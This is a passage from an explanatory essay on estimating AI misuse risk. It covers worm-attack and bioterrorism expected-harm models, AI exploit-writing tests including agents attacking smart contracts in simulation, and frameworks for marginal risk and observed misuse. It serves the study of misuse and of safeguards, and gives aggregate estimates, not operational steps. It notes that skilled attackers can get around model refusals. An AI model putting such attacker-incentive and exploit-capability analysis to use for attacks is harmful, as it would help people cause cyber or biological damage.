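Capability is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the class could launch such a worm within the year if it wanted to. Willingness is the probability that at least one member of the class would launch one if able. *P* is the probability of at least one attack from any class, and *D* is the damage. If *P* were 20% and *D* were $10 billion, the expected damage would be $2 billion a year. The model covers only the first major attack, because that attack might frighten defenders into action or inspire imitators, which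 would change the odds of a second.

To find the marginal risk, Halstead and Righetti run the model twice, once with AI as it was at the time of their survey and once in a scenario they call "Elite Exploit Uplift". In this scenario, a study finds that frontier models enable a quarter of individual professional hackers to write elite exploits after three months of full-time work. They assume the models are open-weight and have no safeguards, and they leave out any benefit to defenders, who could use the same models to find and fix flaws first.

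### Who would release a worm

The historical record suggests that hobbyists once had both the means and the will to launch major attacks. Halstead and Righetti use Tom Johansmeyer's dataset of 17 major worm attacks, most of them from before 2005. Individuals with modest skills seem to have launched many of these, some to cause disruption and some apparently to show off. ILOVEYOU, released in 2000, infected about 50 million computers. Only four of the 17 worms damaged data, so the record is better evidence of people's willingness to cause chaos than of their willingness to destroy files. The wave of attacks ended after Microsoft and other companies improved email filters and began to repair flaws on a regular schedule. Hobbyists stopped because they could no longer carry out such attacks, so considering their intent gives no reason to lower estimates of the risk from this group.

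Criminal groups risk more with a worm than with a targeted break-in. A worm reaches many more victims, but it also attracts more police attention and may hit computers in the country that shelters the group. The Conficker worm, which infected about 10 million machines from 2008 onward, drew so much attention that the Ukrainian criminals who built it found it "too hot to use" and never launched a major attack with it. Russia rarely prosecutes hackers, but it arrested members of DarkSide after their attack on the Colonial Pipeline caused a diplomatic incident with the United States. Worms are also less attractive as a business because negotiating ransoms with thousands of small victims takes more work than negotiating with a few rich ones.

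Most states have even less reason to release a worm. It can spread back to the country that launched it or to that country's allies, as NotPetya did when it damaged Russian companies. A state that puts an elite exploit into a worm also gives up its value for espionage, which governments largely tolerate from one another. These considerations may matter less in wartime, and NotPetya was part of a war.

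North Korea is the most worrying exception. Sanctions have left it short of money, and it has little to fear from further diplomatic trouble and few internet-facing systems of its own to protect. Yet the bitcoin addresses linked to its WannaCry worm received only about $250,000, and it is unclear whether North Korea ever cashed this out. Its hackers made far more from targeted attacks, stealing $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in one and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange in another.

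In terms of the attacker's condition, North Korea has a very good alternative to worms. The comparison somewhat overstates the alternative's advantage, because WannaCry's code and payment system contained serious errors, and some researchers suspect that it escaped before it was ready. A competent version would have earned more. North Korea has not released a similar worm since, but this may be because it has lacked an elite exploit to build one with.

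Halstead and Righetti estimated willingness themselves and surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The table gives the median answers for the probability that at least one member of each class would launch a data-damaging worm within a year if they were able to. The last column gives Halstead and Righetti's own estimate of whether a member of that class could already write an elite exploit with a year's work.

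| Threat actor | Approximate number | Willingness: Halstead and Righetti | Willingness: experts | Willingness: forecasters | Able to write an elite exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hacker | 1 million | 99% | 90% | 99% | About 0% |
| Professional hacker working alone | 10,000–100,000 | 85% | 85% | 99% | 0.1% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 100–1,000 | 4% | 60% | 90% | 6% |
| State team of 100 | 10–50 | 4% | 57% | 18% | 33% |
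| State team of 1,000 | 5 | 3% | 35% | 5% | 95% |

On Halstead and Righetti's figures, the willing actors lack the ability, and most of the capable ones have no intent. This is the most favourable form of the intent-based case, but a tool that gave the willing actors the ability they lack would remove most of the protection.

The 99% for hobbyists is the chance that at least one of about a million people would release a worm, not the share of them who would. If each decides independently, one willing hobbyist in about 217,000 is enough to produce that figure. The 3% for the five strongest states works out to about 0.6% per state per year. When enough people have the capability to do great harm, it can be nearly certain that someone will try, even if almost none of them would.

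The estimates for the third class, which includes criminal gangs and well-funded terrorist groups, are much further apart. Halstead and Righetti chose 4% because some of these groups could have built destructive worms between 1998 and 2008, but none released one expecting it to cause damage on a national or global scale. They also reasoned that there are far fewer such groups than lone hackers, and so fewer chances that one of them is reckless. The experts' median was 15 times as high, and the forecasters' was more than 20 times as high. The model multiplies willingness by capability, so using the higher figures raises the estimated chance of an attack from this class by the same factor.

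These medians come from only four experts and 13 forecasters who answered the questions on willingness, so the experts' median is the midpoint between two people's answers. Across the whole sample, individual answers for every class ranged from close to 0% to more than 60%. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts. They sent respondents a short version of the analysis but left out their own estimates to avoid influencing the answers. Respondents had no chance to discuss the question with one another, so some of the disagreement may come from people thinking of different facts. Halstead and Righetti have low confidence in their own figures for the three upper classes.

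### How much damage the model predicts

The damage figure is Halstead and Righetti's own, as they did not ask the survey respondents about it. Their best source on NotPetya is an academic study that found direct losses of $1.8 billion at eight companies and a $7.3 billion fall in revenue among firms that depended on them. WannaCry could have been much worse if a security researcher had not found a way to switch it off after seven hours. NotPetya's developers had designed it to stay mostly within Ukraine. An attacker's aims affect how much harm an attack does as well as whether it happens, and a hobbyist who wanted chaos would have no reason to limit the spread.

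They estimate that worst-case versions of the two worms could have done about $100 billion of damage in 2017. For a worm released today, they estimate a range of $10 billion to about $150 billion, and they drew on scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's of London for the upper end. Elsewhere they give the lower end as $1 billion. The discrepancy has little effect on the average but makes the results harder to check.

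With their median estimates of capability and willingness, the formula gives roughly a 4% chance of a major attack in a year without further progress in AI, nearly all of it from states. The historical rate from 2009 to 2025 is about 13% a year, but this rests on two attacks that followed the same leak. With Elite Exploit Uplift, the model adds between $1 billion and $10 billion of expected damage a year from the first attack. The uncertainty around each estimate spans a factor of 10 to 100.

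The totals based on the median estimates of Halstead and Righetti, the experts, and the forecasters mostly fall within a factor of ten of each other. But the three groups attribute the damage to quite different attackers, which makes this agreement less reassuring. One group's high figure for gangs and another's high figure for states can produce similar totals even if both figures are wrong.

Halstead and Righetti also asked respondents to estimate the overall risk without breaking it into parts. The median expert put the chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41% if Elite Exploit Uplift occurred, about 3.5 times the figure without it. The median forecaster put it at 15%, three times the figure without it. With the uplift, expected damage from all such worms in the year rose from $15 billion to $67 billion for the median expert and from $10 billion to $33 billion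 for the median forecaster. Halstead and Righetti consider the damage estimates without the uplift implausibly high, because past attacks imply only about $1 billion a year. The relative increases are probably more useful than the absolute figures.

The model's estimate may be too low because Halstead and Righetti assume that all members of a class are equally capable. Under that assumption, a capability of 25% means a one-in-four chance that the whole class can launch a worm, and multiplying it by their willingness figure of 85% gives a 21% chance of an attack. The chance is higher if only a quarter of individual professionals can launch one. An 85% chance of at least one willing hacker implies about 1.9 willing hackers on average. If a quarter of these are able, there are about 0.47 on average who are both willing and able, and the chance of at least one is 38%. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge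 that it might have been better to include the number of actors as a separate variable.

The direct estimates of risk come from the first round of the survey, which had 21 respondents, eight of them experts. That round took place before models became much better at writing exploits in 2026, and its forecast of when the capability would arrive already looks conservative. These numbers are a rough guide to scale. The model's structure is more durable, because anyone who disagrees with a willingness estimate can replace it and see what changes.

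Respondents expected a closed model that refuses harmful requests to stop mainly hobbyists and lone professionals, since more sophisticated attackers could get around the refusals. According to the willingness estimates, these two classes are the most likely to include someone who would release a worm. Such safeguards may therefore be more useful than a developer would conclude from attackers' capability alone.

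### Measuring attacks by revenue

Surveys are a weak way to learn whether an attack would be profitable. For some kinds of cybercrime, researchers can instead measure the costs and returns directly by letting an AI system attempt the attack in a safe setting and calculating what the attack would have earned.

Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models weaken the trade-off between reaching many victims and studying each one. Ransomware attackers ordinarily make the same demand of every victim, because reading each victim's files would take a person too long. A model can read them cheaply and adjust the demand to what it finds. In a test on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, a model working without human help found evidence of an executive's affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Carlini and colleagues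 found some of these attacks still too expensive to run widely, but expected the incentive to grow as models became cheaper. If they are right, targeted attacks could become worthwhile against many people whom attackers would once have ignored.

A study Anthropic published in December 2025 applied the idea to smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. Researchers ran AI agents in simulation against 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two new flaws that an attacker could have used to take $3,694. Running the search with GPT-5, one of the models, cost $3,476 in computing.

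The attack came close to meeting the attacker's condition, even though two contracts out of 2,849 looks negligible as a success rate. It made $218 before counting the attacker's time, the risk of punishment or anything else the attacker might have done instead, so few people would have bothered. A modest fall in the cost of computing, or a slightly better model, would make the attack worthwhile.

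Smart contracts suit this method unusually well because the stolen money is both the attacker's revenue and most of the victim's loss. In other attacks, revenue and loss can be very different. WannaCry took in about $250,000 and did at least $1 billion of damage, roughly 4,000 times as much. Revenue helps predict whether profit-seeking criminals will attack, but it would be a very poor estimate of the damage a worm does to others.

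### How quickly the discount can shrink

The influence operation shows how the price of an attack affects the gap between the ceiling and what an attacker would choose. Suppose that the operator, still with $1 million and a full cost of $0.006 per post, gets a payoff in dollars of 20 times the square root of the number of posts. The first posts then matter most, since later ones increasingly reach people who have already seen the message. For *n* posts:

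*Profit = 20√n − 0.006n*

Profit is highest at about 2.8 million posts, the point where one more post brings in what it costs. The operator spends about $16,700, gains about $33,300 and leaves the rest of the budget unspent. The ceiling of 167 million posts is about 60 times the number the operator would choose.

If the full cost per post falls tenfold, to $0.0006, the ceiling rises tenfold, to 1.67 billion posts, and the operator's best choice rises a hundredfold, to about 278 million. The ceiling is then 6 times the best choice, down from 60 times. At $0.0001 per post the gap disappears, because the operator would want 10 billion posts and could afford exactly that many.

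| Full cost per post | Ceiling | Most profitable number | Ceiling divided by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.505 (human writer) | 2 million | 392 | About 5,050 |
| $0.006 | 167 million | 2.8 million | 60 |
| $0.0006 | 1.67 billion | 278 million | 6 |
| $0.0001 | 10 billion | 10 billion | 1 |

The first row uses the cost of a human writer from the earlier example. Replacing the writer with AI raises the ceiling about 84-fold but raises the number of posts the operator would choose about 7,100-fold. An analyst who had correctly observed for years that this operator used only a tiny part of its budget would have badly underestimated how much it would post with AI.

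Fixed costs and other ways to make money can make the change more abrupt. At $0.006 per post, the operator would earn a profit of about $16,700, so it would post nothing if it could make $20,000 another way. After the tenfold fall in cost, its profit from posting would be about $167,000, and it would publish 278 million posts.

How fast the gap closes depends on the payoff curve, which nobody knows for real influence operations. If the payoff grew with the logarithm of the number of posts, so that each tenfold increase added the same amount, a tenfold fall in cost would raise both the ceiling and the best choice tenfold. The gap, as a ratio, would then stay the same until the operation reached its budget or some other limit. Accounts make up most of the cost here, so even free text would raise the best choice only to 4 million posts. A tenfold fall in cost would also require much cheaper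 accounts.

Skilled labour has been the main expense in software exploitation, and costs there may fall faster. Halstead and Righetti describe Anthropic's tests on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, for about $4,000, and these worked only with some of the browser's protections removed. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026, produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws. Anthropic was testing its own models, and without the cost of the second run, the price per exploit for Mythos can't be calculated. Still, the results suggest that an estimate of what attackers will find too expensive can go out of date within months. An analyst who relies on such an estimate should work out how far costs would have to fall before the attack became worthwhile, and check again with each new model.

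## The case for expected-harm models

Anyone deciding whether to release a model or how much to spend on a safeguard needs to know how many people would attack, how often they would succeed and how much harm each successful attack would do. Expected-harm models keep capability and intent as separate terms in one estimate. The worm model only partly did this, because its willingness term also included the number of attackers.

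Supporters of expected-harm models accept that many of the numbers are guesses. They argue that any decision about misuse rests on similar guesses, and that others can challenge a guess only once someone has written it down. Two people who disagree about releasing an AI model may agree about what it can do and how deadly an attack would be, and differ only over how many people would attempt one. They can discover this if they estimate each quantity separately.

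### A model of epidemic terrorism

Righetti (2025), a co-author of the worm model, works through a full example in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He asks how much more likely an epidemic would become if an AI system passed certain capability tests. He considers one kind of attack, in which an individual or a group of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, releases an engineered virus that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model leaves out states, larger groups and agents such as anthrax that do not cause epidemics, so it covers only part of the biological risk. Righetti chose these attackers partly because they are the least able today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference.

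The model has six terms:

*Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D*

*A* is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money. *L* is the probability that such a person could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and *O* is the probability that they would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it. *R* is the number of attempts per person per year, *E* is the probability that a release causes an epidemic, and *D* is the number of deaths if it does. In the simpler formula for expected harm, *A* and *R* determine the number of attempts; *L*, *O* and *E* determine the probability of success; and *D* is the harm per success.

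### How many people could do it

Righetti divides potential attackers into people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. He counts only those who could afford the equipment. For the PhDs, he starts with about 2,600 new American graduates a year. He multiplies by 16 for the number of comparable year groups of working age, by 0.6 for the share with enough money, and by 3.5 to extend the estimate from the United States to the world. This gives about 87,000, which he raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates. He puts the STEM group at about 20 million and everyone else at about 200 million.

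Laboratory success is much harder to estimate. Some experts told Righetti that even a biology PhD would struggle to make a known virus outside their own specialty, while others thought that most novices could learn. When he wrote, he knew of no public study that measured how novices perform in a laboratory. He combined earlier estimates, error rates in other technical work, and a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, whose answers ranged over several orders of magnitude. He put the chance of success at 20% for PhDs, with a 90% interval from 5% to 50%, and at 1% for STEM graduates, with an interval from 0.1% to 4%. For everyone else he used 0.05%, which appears as 0.1% in his summary tables.

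These percentages depend on how long people keep trying. Using terrorist case studies and the survey, Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. Of those who spend a month, 32% would spend three months and 8% would spend a year. Yet in the survey, most of the predicted success among STEM graduates came from those who would persist for at least a year. To raise the group's success rate substantially, an AI system would have to help people who would otherwise give up after three to six months.

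The next term, *O*, covers what could stop a person who has the laboratory skills, such as trouble obtaining materials or attention from the police. Righetti compares a wide range of past plots, including 581 terrorist attempts to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 45% of which succeeded. He makes an adjustment because anyone who has mastered the laboratory work is probably more capable and persistent than average. His detailed table gives success rates of 65% for PhDs and 26% for the other groups.

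Other tables in the same work give almost the same numbers but label them as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". The figure for the two less expert groups also differs between one of these tables (33%) and a passage of the text (50%). The numbers come close to the published totals only if they are read as success rates. If 26% were the share of people who were stopped, about 232,000 people could carry out an attack today, but Righetti reports 89,000.

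### How many would try

The attempt rate, *R*, is the rate at which people would spend at least a month in a given year trying to make a virus as a weapon. Terrorists have never caused an epidemic this way, so Righetti has no direct record and draws on four kinds of indirect evidence.

| Evidence | Attempts per million people a year | Righetti's use of it |
|---|---|---|
| Past pursuit of biological weapons | About 0.01 for STEM graduates | Estimate |
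| Other rare kinds of violence | About 0.1 | Estimate |
| Number of people with extreme beliefs, times the share who act on such beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Lower bound |
| Survey of experts and superforecasters | 1 to 100 for PhDs; 0.01 to 100 for STEM graduates | Upper bound |

The figure from past cases is based on very few people. One database lists 13 instances of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and about half of them seem to have had STEM degrees. A separate review of cases found about two STEM graduates who might have switched to an epidemic agent if they could. Righetti treats this as two attempts in 200 million person-years. Thirty years at today's 20 million STEM graduates would be 600 million person-years and would make the rate a third as high, so his figure implies that there were far fewer STEM graduates for most of the period.

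He compares epidemic terrorism with mass shootings, serial killings, suicides by pilots and attempts to assassinate American presidents. He thinks it is probably more than ten times rarer than any of these, but also that databases miss many attempts. He therefore assumes that attempts worldwide are about as frequent as the publicly listed attempts by Americans to assassinate their president. The undercount could be large. Public sources list about eight American incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or 0.3 a year, but some experts told him that people actually set out to use it more than ten times a year.

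Righetti gives the survey less weight because he suspects some respondents misread the question. His final rates per million people are 0.3 for PhDs, 0.03 for STEM graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. PhDs get a higher rate partly because they are more likely to think of such an attack and to expect it to work. The 90% intervals for PhDs and STEM graduates run from a tenth of the central figure to ten times it.

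If these rates applied to everyone in the three groups, including people who would fail, there would be two or three serious attempts a year worldwide, nearly all by people without the necessary skills. The public record shows far fewer. Either most attempts stay hidden, or people who expect to fail rarely try, or the rates are too high.

### From a release to deaths

A released virus might not spread. Righetti estimates a 40% chance that any known design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker would identify one, and an 80% chance that the virus would then take hold. The product is 16%, which he rounds to 20%, with an interval from 10% to 40%. This term is the hardest for outsiders to check, because he relies heavily on private conversations and withholds details that could help an attacker. Survey respondents split into two groups over whether a suitable design exists.

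He uses a figure of 2.5 million deaths for an epidemic that does take hold, with an interval from 100,000 to 10 million. He bases this mainly on natural epidemics. Most of the averages he compares lie between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but they depend heavily on rare epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. Without those, the averages fall to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

### What a more capable AI system would change

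Righetti then supposes that an AI system has passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial finds that the system raises by 10 percentage points the share of STEM graduates who can complete the laboratory work for an influenza strain within three months. In the second, the system helps STEM graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models described earlier found no significant effect, which is some evidence that models of that generation fell short of the first test.

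Righetti raises laboratory success from 1% to 11% for STEM graduates and also raises it for the other two groups. He leaves practical success unchanged. The AI system helps with planning, but the people it newly enables are less exceptional than those who could succeed without it, and he assumes that these effects roughly cancel out. He also doubles the attempt rates of the two less expert groups because he expects more people to try something they think will work.

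The table multiplies his central estimates. Where a cell has two values, the second is for the scenario with the AI system.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Practical success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People able to attack | 19,500 → 39,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 26,000 → 520,000 |
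| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of an attack in a year | 0.59% → 1.17% | 0.16% → 3.43% | 0.03% → 1.04% |

Righetti's published totals differ slightly from these products. He reports that the number of able people rises from 89,000 (90% interval 23,000 to 405,000) to 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million), and that the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%).

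The number of able people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold, because about 98% of the newly able people in the table do not have a biology PhD, and Righetti gives this group much lower attempt rates. People with PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without the AI system and about a fifth with it. A safeguard that stopped only novices would therefore do little about today's risk but would remove most of the risk in the AI scenario.

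Part of the sevenfold increase comes from Righetti's assumption that attempt rates would double. Without it, the risk in the table would have risen about 4.4-fold, to 0.68%. His reason for the assumption is plausible, but he has no data on how people would respond to such a system. He also shows that the terms interact strongly. The median estimate stays below 10,000 deaths a year if only the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates is raised to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate is raised to one per million, but it exceeds 100,000 if both are raised.

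The published totals do not match the products exactly because they come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each term from its range, multiplies the values and repeats this 100,000 times. Righetti reports the median result. The difference matters most for deaths, where his central estimates multiply to about 3,800 a year without the AI system and 28,000 with it, but he reports 2,000 (146 to 35,000) and 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). He values the additional deaths at about $100 billion a year, using a standard US figure of about $8.75 million per life.

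He calls these figures expected deaths, but they are medians, and a few very deadly outcomes pull the mean far above them. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, intervals this wide imply a mean about four times the median. Comparing the AI scenario with other risks by expected harm would then require a figure above 50,000 deaths a year, not the median of 14,000.

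In a further scenario, AI or other tools also help attackers find more dangerous viruses. This raises the annual chance of an epidemic only to 1.3%, but the median rises to 52,000 deaths a year because Righetti assumes each epidemic would kill four times as many people. None of his scenarios includes new safeguards, since he wants to show how much such safeguards might be worth.

### What the reviewers thought

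Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in the spring of 2025 and gave their own estimates for each term. They then gave overall estimates, which could differ from the model's results. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%), and their median estimate of annual deaths rose from 2,000 (100 to 68,000) to 8,000 (550 to 250,000). These figures are close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had already read his estimates and reasoning, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would have been.

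The individual answers varied widely, and some reviewers' 90% intervals did not overlap. Estimating the terms separately shows where the disagreement lies. The median expert expected the AI system to raise the number of able people from 75,000 to 350,000, a proportional increase less than half as large as Righetti's. More laboratory trials could help settle how large this increase would be, but they would do little to narrow the estimates of how many people would try. Righetti expects that term to be harder to improve than the others, except perhaps for governments with secret information.

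### From benchmark scores to damage

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, wants developers to be able to translate their test results into estimates of harm routinely. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that developers' policies set thresholds for capability and none for the risk itself. A developer following such a policy knows when to add safeguards, but not how much they reduce the risk or whether the reduction is enough. In aviation, by contrast, American rules require that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The method has six steps:

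1. Choose a set of scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these factors for attackers who get no meaningful help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
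6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation into a range for the yearly harm.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Its indicators are one benchmark of capture-the-flag challenges and another of real software flaws. The paper estimates that in seven of the nine scenarios, attackers with the best AI systems of late 2025 would do more damage than attackers without AI. Phishing by amateurs has the largest proportional increase. In these estimates, AI mainly increases the number of attackers in some scenarios, and the chance of success or the damage per attack in others.

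The estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies. These decreases may be due more to how the researchers obtained the estimates than to AI. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts. Its explanations suggested that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But it also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline did, which lowers the average when the baseline includes rare, very costly attacks.

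The one scenario that both human experts and the language model estimated gives some idea of the error. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The resulting estimates of the increase in total damage could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human answers are not a firm standard either, because they came from only nine of the 43 experts approached, and one of the nine estimated the number of attackers with AI at only a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline.

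Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates. The method is already useful for finding gaps in the evidence. For example, neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although the largest estimated increase was for phishing.

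### Attackers who respond to defences

Terrorism analysts were debating expected-harm models long before anyone applied them to AI. By 2008, several methods for deciding which American infrastructure to protect used the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability the probability that it succeeds, and consequence the damage. Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that such methods can fail to direct money where it would reduce risk most. The same year, the US National Research Council reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment and questioned, among other things, how the department had modelled terrorists' behaviour.

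The main objection to expected-harm models is that attackers, unlike floods, respond to defences. In an invented example, attackers can misuse an AI system in two ways. They choose route A 90% of the time and succeed in 20% of those attempts, and choose route B 10% of the time and succeed in 15%, so the overall success rate is 19.5%. If the developer blocks route A completely and an analyst keeps the probabilities of each choice fixed, the estimated success rate falls to 1.5%. But if everyone who would have used route A switches to route B, the actual rate falls only to 15%. The estimate is also too low when a developer restricts its own model and attackers move to a competitor's.

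Publishing an estimate can also change the risk. If attackers learn that defenders consider a target safe and have left it lightly guarded, they may choose it for that reason. The probability of an attack then depends partly on the estimate, so an analyst cannot treat that probability as a fixed input.

A separate objection is that multiplying averages can rank threats wrongly when the terms are correlated. For example, two kinds of attack might do equal harm and each be attempted ten times a year. Half of the potential attackers would succeed at the first kind 40% of the time and the other half never would, so the average success rate is 20%. Everyone would succeed at the second kind 30% of the time. Multiplying the averages gives two successes a year for the first kind and three for the second. But if only people with the skill to succeed attempt the first kind, it leads to four successes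 a year and is the more dangerous of the two.

Righetti's model avoids some of this error by treating the three groups separately. If he had combined them and used a single average attempt rate, the estimated chance of an attack today would be about 0.12% a year, instead of the 0.77% he gets by adding the groups' separate estimates. The problem remains within each group, where the people most able to make a virus may be more or less likely than others to want to make one. Murray and colleagues reduce a similar problem by asking experts for the probability of each step given success at the previous one. They also take all the values in each simulation run from the same expert, which keeps that expert's pessimistic estimates for different factors together.

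Supporters of these models recommend keeping them simple, so that others can find the weak assumptions, and giving ranges that reflect the disagreement among experts. Righetti follows this advice and adds a written discussion of the arguments behind each term. He notes that analysts of nuclear terrorism have reached very different conclusions with similar models. This is a reason to distrust any single result, though a shared model lets analysts trace the difference to particular inputs. Ranges handle uncertain inputs well, but they cannot correct a formula that leaves out the attacker's response. In the example of the two routes, the developer could put a wide range around the 90% and still not see that attackers will switch.

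Game-theoretic models include the response directly. Cox and colleagues, whom SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes, recommend models with two levels:

*Attacker: given defence d, choose the attack a(d) with the highest payoff*

*Defender: choose the defence d that leaves the least harm from a(d)*

Suppose the developer in the earlier example can either block route A completely or halve the success rate of both routes. With fixed probabilities, blocking route A looks much better, because it leaves a success rate of 1.5% instead of 9.75%. But an attacker who can choose freely would then use route B and succeed 15% of the time. Halving both rates is therefore better, because the attacker's best option would be route A, with a success rate of 10%.

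To build such a model, an analyst needs to know the attacker's payoffs, which depend on the same costs, motives and alternatives that intent-based analysts study. The analyst must also assume that attackers know the defences and choose well among their options. This assumption is more realistic for states and professional criminals than for lone terrorists, who often make operational mistakes, according to research Righetti cites. The two-level model also assumes that someone will attack. It can help a developer choose between safeguards, but predicting the number of attacks still requires an estimate of how many people would try.

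## The case for starting from observed misuse

Estimating misuse risk requires estimating how many people will try, and records of actual attempts now exist for several kinds of misuse. Fraudsters, spies and propagandists have had access to capable chatbots since late 2022. Analysts who start from observed misuse want estimates to fit what these people have done, and they ask for separate evidence for predictions of anything much worse. They also count only marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, ordinary software and hired help.

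One reason to start from observed misuse is that experts often misjudge who will misuse a technology and how. In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that if the source code for encryption became public, the Soviet Union would break into American networks. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) recalls that the threat turned out to be criminals, who used encryption to hide offences such as sharing child sexual abuse material. A more accurate estimate of Soviet capability would not have corrected this mistake.

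### Three stages of evidence

Goldstein, of Georgetown University, and Sastry, of OpenAI, sort the evidence about any suspected misuse into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use (PPOu).

| Stage | Question | Usual methods | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can the system do this at all? | Experts try to make it do so | Whether attackers would find it useful, or whether testers missed an ability |
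| Performance | How well does it do this, compared with other means? | Benchmarks, experiments, cost models | Whether the results hold outside the test |
| Observed use | Do people use it for this? | Monitoring by providers, journalism, incident databases | What went undetected, and what people will do with later systems |

In June 2023, researchers reported an exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The result attracted attention from policymakers, but it was evidence only that misuse was plausible. The exercise did not compare the chatbots with a search engine, so it could not show how much they added. Goldstein and Sastry say later studies that made this comparison had less clear-cut results.

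In one experiment, researchers sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often. Someone who wanted to fake public opinion could therefore use a model almost as effectively as human writers, and more cheaply. The experiment did not show that anyone was doing so.

At the third stage, Goldstein and Sastry would ask who uses the system, for what and how often. A developer might fear that terrorists will ask a model for help with a chemical weapon, but find that they use it to plan travel and communications instead. Or it might find that the people asking about chemicals work for a poorly equipped state. One such request is much less alarming than repeated requests from dozens of groups. The developer can use the answers to decide which safeguards to build and which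 tests to run next.

Goldstein and Sastry warn policymakers against relying on any one of the three stages, and they do not rank observed use above the other two. People who base their estimates on observed misuse therefore go further than the framework requires.

### Harm beyond existing tools

The marginal-risk test grew out of the debate over open-weight models. An earlier policy brief had urged people to compare such models with closed ones and with older technology, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this advice into a procedure with six steps:

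1. Specify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Judge how easily new or improved defences could counter the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and judged six of them incomplete. They wrote that none of the six was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk to society, though being incomplete did not make the studies wrong.

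The test can produce opposite answers. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had free tools, there was no evidence that they had succeeded with open models, and the models could help defenders too. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with photo-editing software, but open models let non-experts produce them of a specific person, sometimes on a phone, and victims had already suffered documented harm. Removing the models from circulation was no longer feasible.

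The first judgment was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. After the jump in exploit-writing in 2026, the analysis needs to be repeated before anyone relies on that judgment.

In the terms used for expected harm, the quantity is a difference:

*Marginal risk = expected harm with the AI system − expected harm without it*

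Marginal risk is the harm added by AI's availability, which can differ from the total harm in which AI plays a part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraudsters make 10,000 attempts a year without AI, succeed 1% of the time and take $5,000 per success, for a total of $500,000. With AI available, they make 12,000 attempts. Half of these use AI and succeed 1.2% of the time, for $360,000, and the other half succeed 1% of the time, for $300,000. The total is $660,000, so the marginal risk is $160,000. Adding up the losses from every fraud involving AI would give $360,000, more than twice the marginal risk, because many of those frauds would have happened anyway.

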